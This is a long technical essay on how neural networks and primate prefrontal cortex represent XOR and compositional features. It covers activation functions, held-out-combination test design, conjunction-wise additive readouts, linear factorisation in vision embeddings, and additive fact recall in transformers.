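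Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer on pure XOR and found poor cross-condition generalisation for the answer, whatever the activation function. A network needs a second hidden layer, or inputs that already contain a product term, to have a dedicated XOR feature that generalises across conditions.

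### The effect of the activation function

When the inputs do allow a linear solution, the activation function strongly affects what the hidden layer represents after training. Alleman and colleagues placed four clusters of inputs at random positions and trained networks to separate two of the clusters from the other two, using either ReLU or tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The tanh networks came to represent mainly the label, in a form that transferred well, while the ReLU networks kept more of the clusters' original arrangement. Over training, groupings of the clusters unrelated to the task became easier to decode in ReLU networks and harder to decode in tanh networks.

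The reason is the slope of the activation function, which determines how much a unit learns from each input. A ReLU unit has a slope of zero when it is off, so it learns only from inputs that already switch it on, which strengthens its initial response to them. A tanh unit has a small slope wherever its response is strong, whether positive or negative, so it learns most from inputs it doesn't yet distinguish, and its response becomes more uniform within each class. Alleman and colleagues tested this account by capping ReLU at 1, so that it levelled off at both ends. The capped networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks.

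They also moved the clusters gradually from the random arrangement to a square in which the two classes formed an XOR. Tanh networks kept representing mainly the label until the arrangement was close to pure XOR, whereas in ReLU networks the label gradually became less prominent. With more noise in the training inputs, tanh networks behaved more like ReLU networks. The difference between the activation functions also appeared in image classifiers, though its size varied.

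Finding many decodable combinations in a trained ReLU network doesn't show that the network needs them, because ReLU units tend to preserve them. Likewise, the loss of irrelevant features in a tanh network is partly an effect of the activation function.

### Two monkeys learning XOR

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, which Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues published in June 2026, follows two macaques learning an XOR rule from their first encounter with it. The animals saw a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (square or diamond). Only blue with square and green with diamond led to a reward. The animals only had to keep looking at the screen. As they learned, they more often ended unrewarded trials early by looking away.

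Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex during this first experiment and divided the sessions into four stages. They compared the recordings with two models of how neurons respond to colour, shape and their XOR. In the random mixed selectivity model, each neuron's sensitivity to each of the three is an independent draw from the same Gaussian distribution. In the minimal XOR selectivity model, neurons are sensitive only to XOR. The researchers derived this model by asking which responses make XOR easiest to decode at the lowest total firing rate.

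In terms of salience, the random model has s = t, so a decoder for any of the three should transfer at chance. The minimal model has s = 0, so an XOR decoder should transfer perfectly.

| Measure | Random mixed selectivity | Minimal XOR selectivity | Recordings, first to last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding of colour and shape | Succeeds | Fails | Fell for both |
| Decoding of XOR | Succeeds | Succeeds | No significant change |
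| Transfer of an XOR decoder | Chance | Perfect | Rose |
| Share of variance on the first principal component | Low | High | Rose from 0.466 to 0.581 |

In the first stage, the neurons' sensitivities were statistically indistinguishable from the random model. By the last stage, they had moved clearly towards the minimal model. The shape's width, which never mattered for the reward, also became harder to decode, and shattering dimensionality fell.

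An ordinary XOR decoder would have missed this change, because it worked about equally well throughout. The evidence for the change is that colour and shape faded and transfer improved. The shift was only partial, because the first component did not carry all the variance between conditions, as it would in a noise-free population that followed the minimal model exactly. The first stage combined several sessions from each animal, so the early result shows that XOR was decodable early in learning, but not necessarily before any learning.

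### Reward signals and the second experiment

In the first experiment, XOR was true exactly when a reward was coming. Wójcik and colleagues point out that a signal for expected reward, or for preparing a movement, could therefore have entered the prefrontal cortex from elsewhere and looked like an abstract XOR feature. This signal would strengthen with learning, and a decoder for it would transfer between colours and shapes.

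In their second experiment, the researchers added two new colours, pink and khaki, which played the same roles as blue and green. They called a colour's role its context because it determined which shape would bring a reward. They analysed the activity after the colour appeared but before the shape did. The animal couldn't yet know whether a reward would follow, so neither expected reward nor preparation for it could distinguish the contexts.

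The same general pattern appeared in 356 newly recorded neurons. Context remained decodable throughout, but the irrelevant difference between the old and new colour pairs became harder to decode, as did the interaction between pair and context. At first, neurons that distinguished blue from green did not tend to distinguish pink from khaki in the same way (correlation −0.15, not significant). By the last stage the correlation was 0.37, and a context decoder trained on one pair of colours worked about as well on the other pair as an ordinary decoder did.

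The second experiment shows that learning can produce an abstract, task-relevant feature without help from a reward signal. But that feature is context, which a linear readout could get from neurons that respond to individual colours, without combining colour and shape. An XOR decoder did transfer between the old and new colours from the first stage on. The researchers attribute this to the shapes, which were the same for both pairs, but a reward signal would give the same result.

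Older recordings give more direct evidence on XOR. Wójcik and colleagues reanalysed data from four monkeys that had learned to report whether two shapes matched, which is the negation of an XOR. Correct answers earned a reward whether or not the shapes matched, so expected reward could not be confused with the XOR. Neural activity again moved towards the minimal model after training.

### From cortex to artificial networks

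A researcher can apply the same method to an artificial network by saving copies of it during training and measuring, for each copy, how well a, b and a XOR b can be decoded and whether the decoders transfer. The monkey results show why it is useful to measure a and b as well as a XOR b.

The move from random to minimal selectivity is less certain to carry over. Wójcik and colleagues trained artificial networks that converged on the minimal model only when there was a penalty on activity; without it, selectivity stayed randomly mixed. These networks also received XOR as an input, so they show how irrelevant features can fade, but not how a network learns to compute XOR. A network that has to compute XOR is also subject to the limit on a single hidden layer, and ReLU units may preserve the features that XOR combines.

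Learning also doesn't always make brain activity simpler. Some earlier studies linked better performance to higher dimensionality. Wójcik and colleagues suggest this may be because the training methods taught the task in pieces or kept changing which information mattered. Two networks with equal accuracy can differ in geometry because one trained for longer. Fascianelli and colleagues trained recurrent networks on their stay-or-switch task until each reached the same level of performance. The networks that learned quickly had a geometry like that of the monkey that relied more on individual pictures, while the slower ones had a geometry like that of the monkey with the more abstract rule.

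In an artificial network, researchers can also compare every unit and weight at every training step, which was not possible in the monkey study. The researchers in that study moved their electrodes before every session to sample new neurons, so they could track the population but not changes in individual cells. They also could not measure the connections, and they suggest that another brain region may drive the prefrontal cortex early in learning.

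A researcher can also freeze the hidden layers of a copy saved early in training and train only its output layer on the remaining examples. If this copy performs as well as the fully trained network, the early features were sufficient for the task, although the original network may have learned others later. If it performs much worse even with plenty of data, the later changes in the hidden layers improved performance in a way that retraining the output layer could not.

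## Holding out combinations of inputs

The earlier tests require a network's activations, but a test with held-out combinations requires only its outputs. The researcher trains the network on some pairings of parts and tests it on other pairings of the same parts. A lookup table should fail on the new pairings, but some readouts of separate features get them right, so the value of the test depends on which pairings the researcher holds out.

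### The design and its history

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the usual requirements. No combination may appear in both the training and the test data, but every component in the test data, and every rule for combining components, must also appear in the training data. With two properties, such as colour and shape, the combinations form a grid. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, describe a split of this grid by n, the number of values for each property, and k, the number of training combinations that include each value. With n = 4 and k = 2, training covers 8 of the 16 combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh trained image classifiers from scratch and found that adding more values and more combinations improved accuracy on the held-out combinations,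 but adding more images of the same combinations did not.

The best-known early benchmark is SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English that Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). A network has to translate each command into actions, for example "jump left" into a left turn followed by a jump. On a random split of the commands, the best recurrent network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When training included every use of "walk", "run" and "look" but included "jump" only as a one-word command, the best network got 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right. On commands that required longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was 20.8%.

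The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the training outputs, where the left-turn action also occurred in the answers to commands such as "walk left", while the jump action occurred only in the answer to "jump". One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", which is hard to explain if it had learned what "and" does.

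In COGS, a later benchmark, a model must produce the logical structure of English sentences. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that transformers in the original COGS study scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on new combinations. Specialised methods have since reached nearly perfect scores on both benchmarks. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that these methods need either extra training data or drastic architectural changes that nobody has shown to work at larger scale. Ordinary fine-tuning still does poorly on some splits. Fu and Liu fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on SCAN and got 12% on the length split, below the best recurrent network of 2017. Reinforcement learning on the final answers raised this to 18–23%.

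A network can also score high on a test that contains little that is new. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, so that it could infer the rules of another such language from 14 examples. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues replicated the network in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026), and it reached 95.2% accuracy on new queries. But 178 of the 200 test languages used a set of rule forms that had already occurred together in training, so most of what was new was which symbol stood for what. Accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-token queries to 64.5% on eight-token queries, though these lengths were all within the training range. The network also sometimes failed on a chain of two rules even when it answered both parts correctly.

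Longer combinations are also harder for language-model agents. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) tested models on web tasks assembled from familiar modules. Going from three modules to eight reduced the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 85% to 19% and that of GPT-4o-mini from 97% to 46%. Each added module is another chance to fail, but independent failures would have reduced the rates only to about 65% and 92%, so the combination itself must cause much of the difficulty. Both models are small or old by the standards of 2026, so their scores don't show what the strongest systems can do.

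### Why one held-out XOR case decides nothing

Suppose a network learns XOR from (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and the researcher holds out (1,1). OR gives the same answers on all three training cases. A model that adds up one value for each component gives

f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2,

which is above any sensible threshold, so it answers 1, as OR does. XOR requires 0. But the network has no reason to prefer XOR, and a person shown the same three cases might well guess OR. Holding out a different case doesn't help, because a linear classifier can fit any three of the four cases. An answer of 0 would prove little either, since a coin toss produces it half the time.

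The training data have to determine the held-out answer. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) trained small linear networks on facts about entities and three relations, x, y and z, where a step along z always equals a step along x followed by one along y. In one experiment, the training facts about z connected different entities from the facts about x and y, so they didn't determine how z related to the other two. The networks learned the training facts but got only about 3% to 11% of the held-out facts about z right. Rydel then added a single fact that connected the two ends of a known path. After 2,000 further passes through the data, accuracy was 77% for the shallowest networks and 100% for the deeper ones. A researcher who saw only the first result might have concluded that the networks couldn't compose relations.

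A fair version of the XOR test replaces the two values 0 and 1 with several items from two hidden classes, such as A, B and C in one class and D, E and F in the other. The network receives two items and outputs whether they are in the same class, which is the negation of XOR applied to the classes. Training includes every ordered pair that contains C or F, and the other 16 pairs are held out. Each held-out answer now follows from the training data. For example, A and B both match C, so they match each other, and D differs from C, so it also differs from A.

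### What a readout of fixed features can do

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, call this task transitive equivalence and prove that a large class of readouts cannot generalise on it. They consider inputs made of separate components, such as a left item and a right item, and features that are fixed before training. They call the features compositionally structured if the dot product of two inputs' features depends only on how many components the inputs share. A code with a separate unit for each possible value of each component has this property. An infinitely wide network with random weights preserves it, so the results also cover networks in the kernel regime. The condition rules out features that already make A and B similar, because a model could then generalise from that similarity alone.

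The proof is short for two components. If training starts with all readout weights at zero, gradient descent produces weights that are a weighted sum of the training inputs' features. The output for any input is therefore a sum over the training inputs, with each one's coefficient multiplied by its similarity to the new input. Let κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂ be the similarity of inputs that share zero, one and two components. Then

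f(z₁, z₂) = κ₀ · (sum of all coefficients)
+ (κ₁ − κ₀) · (sum for training inputs with z₁ + sum for training inputs with z₂)
+ (κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀) · (coefficient of (z₁, z₂) itself).

A training input that shares both components contributes to every line, and its similarities add up to κ₂, as they should. For a pair that was not in training, the last line is zero, and the other lines add up to a constant plus a value for z₁ plus a value for z₂.

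With more components, the model's output is a sum of one value for each component and one for each combination of components seen in training, including partial ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld call such a model conjunction-wise additive.

Holding out pairs limits how much incidental product terms can help a network. A wide nonlinear layer responds differently to every pair, so a readout can fit any labels on the training pairs, and a probe trained on all the pairs could decode XOR. But training gives no weight to the part of the layer's response specific to a held-out pair, because that part never occurred during training. On new pairs, the readout behaves as if the layer had no product terms.

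### Equivalence is out of reach

Take four of the held-out pairs, (A,B), (D,E), (A,E) and (D,B). The model assigns each a value for the left item plus a value for the right item, so

f(A,B) + f(D,E) = f(A,E) + f(D,B),

because both sides contain A and D on the left and B and E on the right. The items match in the pairs (A,B) and (D,E), whose outputs should be 1. They differ in the other two pairs, whose outputs should be 0. The equation would then require 2 to equal 0.

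Even with a threshold, at least one of the four answers must be wrong, for the same reason as in the original proof about XOR. The 16 held-out pairs divide into four such squares, so a readout of this kind can reach at most 75% accuracy on them. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's simulations with randomly sampled features, the readouts learned the training pairs and scored at chance on the rest.

A similar-looking task, deciding which of two ordered items ranks higher, can be easy because a readout can give each item a rank and subtract. It will then infer that A ranks above C from A above B and B above C, which looks like reasoning but requires no product term. A follow-up, *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026), added one training pair that contradicts the order. The theoretical model still subtracts ranks on new pairs, and on training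 pairs it adds a separate memorised response. Memorising the exception also distorts the ranks, which causes systematic mistakes on other pairs. Language models fine-tuned on such data mostly generalised according to the order, but made the same kinds of mistake.

### Context dependence is within reach

Suppose an input has three components, a context and two features. In context 1 the first feature determines the answer, and in context 2 the second feature does. The effect of each feature depends on the context, so a sum of single-component values can't produce the answer. But suppose that training leaves out only some combinations of the two features, and that both features have appeared in both contexts. A conjunction-wise additive model can then use

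f = g(context, feature 1) + h(context, feature 2),

where g gives the answer indicated by feature 1 in context 1 and is zero in context 2, and h does the reverse. Both terms involve only pairs seen in training. A network that applies the context rule correctly to new feature combinations may therefore be doing no more than adding two stored values.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also describe how to prevent a network from succeeding with a stored value for each pair of cue and feature. Two cues signal context 1 and two others signal context 2. For some features, training leaves out the pairs with one cue for each context. The readout has no stored value for these pairs, so a network has to treat the two cues for a context as equivalent to get them right.

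### Two ways to fail at a task within reach

Even when the right answer is a sum of stored values, training may not find the right values. Lippl and Stachenfeld identify two causes, which they call memorisation leak and shortcut bias.

They show memorisation leak with an addition task. Each item stands for a number, and the output should be the sum of two numbers. Training includes every pair in which at least one item belongs to a chosen set of p items, and the rest are held out. If the numbers average zero, both overall and in the chosen set, the model's output on held-out pairs is the correct sum multiplied by

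m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here S is a single component's share of the total salience, so the shares of the two components and their conjunction add up to 1. If S = 0.4, the conjunction has the remaining 0.2. With p = 1, the slope m is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so the model would answer 4.67 for 3 + 4. With p = 4, the slope is 1.6/1.8 = 0.89.

This happens because gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the training data, and these use all the features that can help. When p = 1, the only chosen item is the one that stands for 0. The item for 4 then appears in training only in pairs with this zero item, so weights on the item or on the pair can produce the answer. Gradient descent splits the answer between them in proportion to salience, two thirds to the item and one third to the pair, and the pair's share is missing when the item appears in a new pair. With p = 4, each item appears in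 four training pairs and its own value helps fit all of them, so the item's share is larger.

The same ratio determined how well decoders transferred between conditions. For binary features with saliences s and t, as defined there, S equals (s² − t²)/(2s²), and the slope for p = 1 becomes (s² − t²)/(s² + t²). This slope is the share of its margin that a decoder for a keeps when b changes. Deeper random ReLU networks give more salience to the full conjunction, and in the limit of infinite depth they encode only that conjunction, so a readout works as a lookup table.

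Shortcut bias appears in the context dependence task. Lippl and Stachenfeld gave each feature six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. They held out only combinations in which feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1. The hardest version, CD-3, leaves out all nine of these combinations. CD-2 leaves out four, and CD-1 leaves out one.

| Version | Feature combinations in training | Training accuracy from context alone | Kernel models on held-out cases | Vision networks on held-out cases |
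|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-1 | 35 of 36 | 18/35 (51%) | Usually correct | Above chance |
| CD-2 | 32 of 36 | 9/16 (56%) | Usually correct | Above chance |
| CD-3 | 27 of 36 | 2/3 (67%) | Mostly wrong | Below chance |

In CD-3, a model can get two thirds of the training cases right by answering "category 1" in context 1 and "category 2" in context 2. It can then memorise the remaining third. This shortcut gives the wrong answer on every held-out case, which explains why accuracy can fall below chance. Each kernel model got either all or none of the held-out cases right. For CD-3, a model succeeded only if pairs of components were highly salient compared with single components. This relative salience depended on the network's depth and activation function.

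Adding a training example can even reduce the margin on a held-out combination. Suppose the correct answer is b, and training includes only (0,0) and (0,1). With S = 0.4, the model keeps 0.67 of its margin when a changes to 1. If training also includes (1,0), the margin on (1,1) falls to 0.47, assuming that inputs with nothing in common have zero similarity. The margin falls because a = 1 always occurs with b = 0 in the enlarged training set, so the model relies partly on a to predict the answer.

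### Tests on vision networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the theory on networks that do learn features. Each input combined several images, one for each component, and each image's category determined its component's value. They trained convolutional networks (ConvNets) on handwritten digits, and residual networks (ResNets) and Vision Transformers on small colour photographs. They assigned categories to values at random in each run to keep similarities between categories from influencing the results.

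A conjunction-wise additive model predicted the networks' average responses to held-out combinations well on addition and context dependence. For the ConvNets on context dependence, it generally explained more than 95% of the variation. By itself this is modest evidence, because the correct solutions to both tasks are conjunction-wise additive, so any network that solved them would fit. The errors are more informative. On addition, the outputs for new pairs were a shrunken version of the correct sums, as memorisation leak predicts. The shrinkage was smaller when training included more rows and columns of the grid, and when the images were further apart, which made a ConvNet's activations less specific to the pair. The effect of distance was much weaker in Vision Transformers. On CD-3, all three kinds of network did worse than chance.

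The agreement is qualitative. The salience of single components changed substantially while the ConvNets were training, so these networks were not in the kernel regime, and their slopes did not match the formula. One of the larger training sets also gave a smaller slope than the theory predicts. Lippl and Stachenfeld also note that they offer no quantitative bounds for deep networks, did not test very large models, and did not cover inputs of variable length. They examined 1,800 existing image models whose features only partly met their definition. The models' average behaviour was still roughly conjunction-wise additive and none generalised systematically on transitive equivalence, but salience no longer predicted the errors on addition.

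### How feature learning gets past the limit

The theorem covers only fixed features. Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on transitive equivalence. Networks in the kernel regime failed on the held-out pairs, while those in the feature-learning regime succeeded. In the successful networks, each hidden unit had the same weights for all the items in a class. Feature learning here favours solutions that use few units, and one unit that responds to any pair of items from the first class can replace separate units for (A,C), (C,B) and the rest. Such a unit also responds to (A,B), which was not in the training data.

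The same happened to some extent in ConvNets. They failed completely when the two digits lay on top of each other and improved as the digits moved apart. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), a related study of same–different judgements, reports that networks in the feature-learning regime learn the task from few examples and mostly ignore irrelevant visual details.

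Success on transitive equivalence therefore rules out a readout of fixed, compositionally structured features. The successful networks have learned the hidden classes, but their output layer still sums units for particular pairings of classes, much as in Glasgow's XOR network, so they need not compute "same class" as a value anywhere before the output.

### A necessary and sufficient condition

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, Li (2025) derives conditions that guarantee a network generalizes to held-out combinations. The main example is the parity of three bits, a, b and c, with two of the eight inputs held out.

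| a | b | c | a XOR b | Answer | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Training |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Training |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Training |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Training |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Training |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Training |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Test |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Test |

Li's network has two modules. One computes a hidden value h from only a and b, and the other computes the answer from h and c. The researcher does not specify what h should be. Suppose h takes only two values in training.

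The inputs 000 and 010 have different answers but the same c, so h must take one of its two values for (0,0) and the other for (0,1). The answers to 001 and 011 are 1 and 0, so when c is 1, the h of (0,0) gives 1 and the h of (0,1) gives 0. The answer to 101 is 0, so (1,0) must have the same h as (0,1). The answer to 111 is 1, so (1,1) must have the same h as (0,0). The hidden value is therefore a XOR b, up to a change of labels. For the held-out input 100, the answer module receives the same h and c as for 010, so it correctly outputs 1. For 110, it receives the same h and c as for 000, so it correctly outputs 0.

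The general condition has three parts. The network's modules must be connected in the same way as the steps of a correct solution. On the training data, each hidden value must correspond to only one value of the matching intermediate result. And the module must use no more distinct values than that result has. Li gives a computer-checked proof that a network meeting this condition answers correctly on the test data if the training answers are correct and each step of the correct solution receives only inputs that also occur in training.

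In the experiment, Li kept the number of hidden values small by adding noise to h and penalising its size. The full network got both held-out inputs right in all 25 runs. An ordinary fully connected network got both wrong every time, as did versions that lacked any one of the three conditions. Removing the inputs 001 and 011, for instance, leaves four training cases in which the answer is b. The network can then set h equal to b, which fits the training data but gives the wrong answer to both test inputs.

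The ordinary network's score of 0% has a similar explanation. In all six training cases, a is 0 whenever c is 0, and the answer then equals b. A network that continues to answer b when c is 0 gets both test inputs wrong, even though it fits the training data as well as parity does. As with the single XOR case, the data alone don't determine the answer, and the preference for parity comes from the architecture and the penalty.

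A correct answer on this split wouldn't identify the intermediate value either. A network that first computes b XOR c and then combines it with a also meets the conditions, because every input to each of its steps occurs in training. The split also doesn't rule out a conjunction-wise additive readout in principle, because both test inputs contain a pair (a, b) that occurred in training, and a value stored for that pair could supply the right answer.

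The claim that the condition is necessary is weaker than it sounds. Li assumes that a network can provably generalise only if each of its modules received, during training, every input it receives at test, or an equivalent condition holds. The proof then uses the successful network itself as the reference solution, so a network that generalises needn't follow the steps a researcher has in mind.

### Choosing a split that a readout cannot pass

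The following checks apply to tasks with two components unless they mention more.

- Find four held-out pairs that form a square, such as (A,B), (D,E), (A,E) and (D,B), in which one diagonal has the answer 1 and the other has 0. If the held-out set has no such square, a sum of component values may be enough.
- With three or more components, list every partial combination that occurs in both the training data and the test inputs. If the right answers can be written as a sum of values for these combinations, hold out more of them.
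- Derive each held-out answer from the training data by hand, and look for simpler rules, such as OR or "answer b", that fit the training data equally well.
- Use several items in each class and hold out enough complete squares for the result to be clear. Then require an accuracy well above 75%, the most that a sum of component values can reach.
- Calculate how well each component alone predicts the training answers. If one does much better than chance, as context does in CD-3, a failure on the held-out cases may reflect that shortcut.
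- Assign items to classes at random and repeat the experiment with new assignments, so that items in the same class don't resemble each other from the start.
- Check that the held-out combinations are new to the network in every relevant sense. The answers to "walk left" taught SCAN networks how to use a left turn, and a pretrained language model may have read the whole benchmark. Invented items reduce this risk.
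- Require the network to answer directly, without writing out intermediate steps. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a language model inside a program that splits long tasks into short ones, and the system then handled tasks 2 to 64 times longer than those in training. Much of the composition in such a system takes place outside the network.
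- Run the earlier test with frozen hidden layers on the same split, to check that a readout of the features present before training on the task fails.

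## When adding up separate features is the compositional solution

For many tasks, a sum of component values is the right mechanism. A vision model that has seen grey elephants and pink flamingos should be able to name both the colour and the animal in a picture of a pink elephant. Its answer about each should not depend on the other. A linear readout that gives each part a fixed weight suits this task. A separate feature for "pink elephant" would add nothing useful and might interfere.

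### Three requirements and a theorem

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that a model must represent parts as a sum if it recognises them reliably enough. They describe each image by k concepts, such as colour and shape. They keep the network fixed, train a linear probe for each concept on some of the combinations, and set three requirements.

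- Divisibility: for every combination of values, some list of activations exists that the probes would label with that combination.
- Transferability: whichever permitted training set the probes learn from, they identify every concept correctly in every combination.
- Stability: probes trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, but divisibility alone sets a minimum width for the layer. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations of three binary concepts. In general, k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has.

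The theorem assumes binary concepts and linear probes trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. If all three requirements hold, the activations for a combination (c₁, …, cₖ) are

z = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + uₖ(cₖ),

with one vector per concept that depends only on that concept's value. Changing one concept also moves the activations in a direction perpendicular to the change for any other concept. This structure is called linear factorisation. With ten binary concepts, 20 vectors generate all 1,024 combinations.

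The result holds for two families of training sets. The first includes every set with just over half of the combinations (513 combinations for ten concepts). The second includes every set consisting of one combination and all those that differ from it in exactly one concept (11 combinations for ten concepts).

The proof is easiest to follow with the small sets. Gradient descent on this loss approaches the probe with the widest margin. In each small set, only one example has the changed colour, so that example must lie on the edge of the colour probe's margin. Every combination is that one example in some training set, and stability means that every set gives the same probe. The colour score therefore takes only two values across all combinations. A widest-margin probe points along the shortest line between the two classes, and Uselis and colleagues show that this line joins two combinations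 that differ only in colour. Changing the colour therefore always adds the same vector, whatever else is in the image. This vector is perpendicular to the direction for shape, because changing the colour does not change the shape score.

They also prove the converse. Under the same assumptions, activations with this structure guarantee transfer and stability.

Exact stability is a demanding condition, which Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealisation. The theorem also assumes a linear readout, and that assumption matters. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear output network in place of the usual linear one. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs the transformer still arranged the numbers in a circle,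 and there the linear probe succeeded. A nonlinear output network therefore permits linear structure but doesn't require it. The theorem is best understood as a result about what linear readouts need, not about every possible way of recognising parts.

### Decodable but not additive

Linear probes can be accurate for every concept even when the activations do not factorise linearly. A probe is accurate as long as each combination falls on the correct side of a boundary, no matter where on that side it lies. Uselis and colleagues constructed examples with two concepts in which the probes are perfect but a sum of one vector per concept explains as little as 32% of the variance.

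The same gap appears in trained networks. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch, varying the share of combinations in the training data. They compared the networks' accuracy on unseen combinations with that of new probes trained on all combinations. R² is the share of variance that a sum of concept vectors explains.

| Combinations in training | New probes trained on all combinations | R² of the sum | Network on unseen combinations |
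|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Low | Chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | Rising | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | About 100% | Above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, the activations contain all the information about both concepts, but the network's own readout gets 20–40% of the answers wrong on unseen combinations. The arrangement of that information changes from one combination to another, so weights learned on familiar combinations don't work on new ones. Training on more varied combinations fixed this, but adding more images of the same combinations did not.

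Once the activations are a sum, very little data is enough. For example,

z(blue, square) = z(blue, circle) + z(red, square) − z(red, circle),

so three familiar combinations determine the fourth. Uselis and colleagues proved that two training combinations per value can be enough for perfect accuracy on all the others, provided that the concept vectors are linearly independent apart from one unavoidable overlap. They tried this with pretrained models, estimating the vectors from two combinations per value. The best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept in every dataset, but no model did well on everything.

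### How closely pretrained models fit

In the 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues measured linear factorisation in three families of pretrained vision models. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, and DINO learns from images alone. They kept only the directions that the concept probes use, rescaled them to equal variance, and then estimated the vector for a value such as "red" by averaging the activations of all images with that value. Without rescaling, a single strong concept can make the fit look much better than it is. In one of their illustrations, the activations carry no information about the second concept, yet R² is 0.99 before rescaling and 0.56 after.

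The pretrained models had an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baseline. The ranges overlap slightly because the datasets differ, but the pretrained models were consistently above the baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average absolute cosine (0 means perpendicular) of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Both structures are therefore only partly present.

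Models with a higher R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations. In the main experiment the probes learned from 10% of the combinations, and the correlation persisted when this share ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%. The relationship flattened where accuracy was already near its maximum. The models differ in size and training data, which could improve both R² and accuracy, so the correlation gives weaker support than the theorem does for the claim that additive structure makes the parts transfer.

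### The trade-off with XOR

Suppose the activations for two binary concepts are exactly u₁(a) + u₂(b). Any linear readout with weights w and constant c then computes

w·u₁(a) + w·u₂(b) + c,

which is a value for a plus a value for b. By the argument in the first section, no threshold on such a score gives XOR. A layer that satisfies the three requirements exactly therefore can't supply XOR to a linear readout.

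Real layers satisfy them only approximately, so it is useful to know how large a product term can be before it damages part recognition. Code a and b as 1 and −1 again, and give each the salience s and their product the salience t, all in perpendicular directions. Train a widest-margin probe for a on three of the four combinations and test it on the fourth. The fraction of the training margin that remains is

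(s² − 2t²) / (s² + 2t²).

Without a product term, the whole margin remains. If s = 2t, a third of it remains and the answer is still correct. If s = t, the margin falls to −1/3 of its full value and the answer is wrong. The answer becomes wrong once t exceeds about 0.71s. As in the previous section, the extra training combination makes this test harsher than it would be after training at a single value of b, because b becomes a misleading clue.

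A probe for XOR trained on all four combinations has a margin of t, so it works for any positive t if the noise is low enough. A layer can therefore support both tasks when t is between 0 and 0.71s, but a stronger product makes XOR easier to read and the parts harder to read reliably. Exact stability rules out product terms altogether, because the probe for a gives the product a weight whose sign depends on which combination is missing from training. When s = 2t, that weight is 0.4 times as large as the weight on a.

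The variance that the sum leaves unexplained in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO is a natural place to look for product terms. The three main datasets contain exactly one image per combination of concept values. dSprites, a set of simple coloured shapes, has 10 × 3 × 6 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 180,000 images. Any quantity measured on such a complete grid is a sum of single-concept terms and terms that depend on two or more concepts jointly, so whatever the single-concept vectors leave unexplained must come from joint terms. The simplest kind of joint term is the product ab.

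Uselis and colleagues found that this remaining variance was spread over many directions with none dominant, and concluded that it was unstructured. But dSprites allows 748 independent pairwise products, and the concept probes use at most 49 directions, so many weak products crowded into those directions could look equally spread out. Neither explanation would mean that a particular XOR is readable. The measure also discards directions that the concept probes don't use, so a model could have an R² of 1 and still have a readable XOR elsewhere in the layer. Determining whether a particular XOR is readable requires probing for it directly, with the controls described earlier.

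### Adding up evidence to recall a fact

Language models also use sums to recall facts. A transformer's activations at the last token are a running total of the outputs of its attention heads and MLP layers, and a linear readout turns the total into a score for each possible next token. Because these steps are linear apart from a normalisation step, researchers can calculate how much each component adds to each token's score.

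Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, using 106 prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads read the subject and raise the scores of things associated with the Colosseum, including "Italy" and "Rome". Others read the relation and raise the scores of many countries, without favouring Italy. A third group does both, and the MLP layers also promote countries in general. "Italy" ranks first because it is both associated with the Colosseum and a country. The runners-up fit this account, since "Albania", in second place, is a country and "Rome", in third, is associated with the Colosseum.

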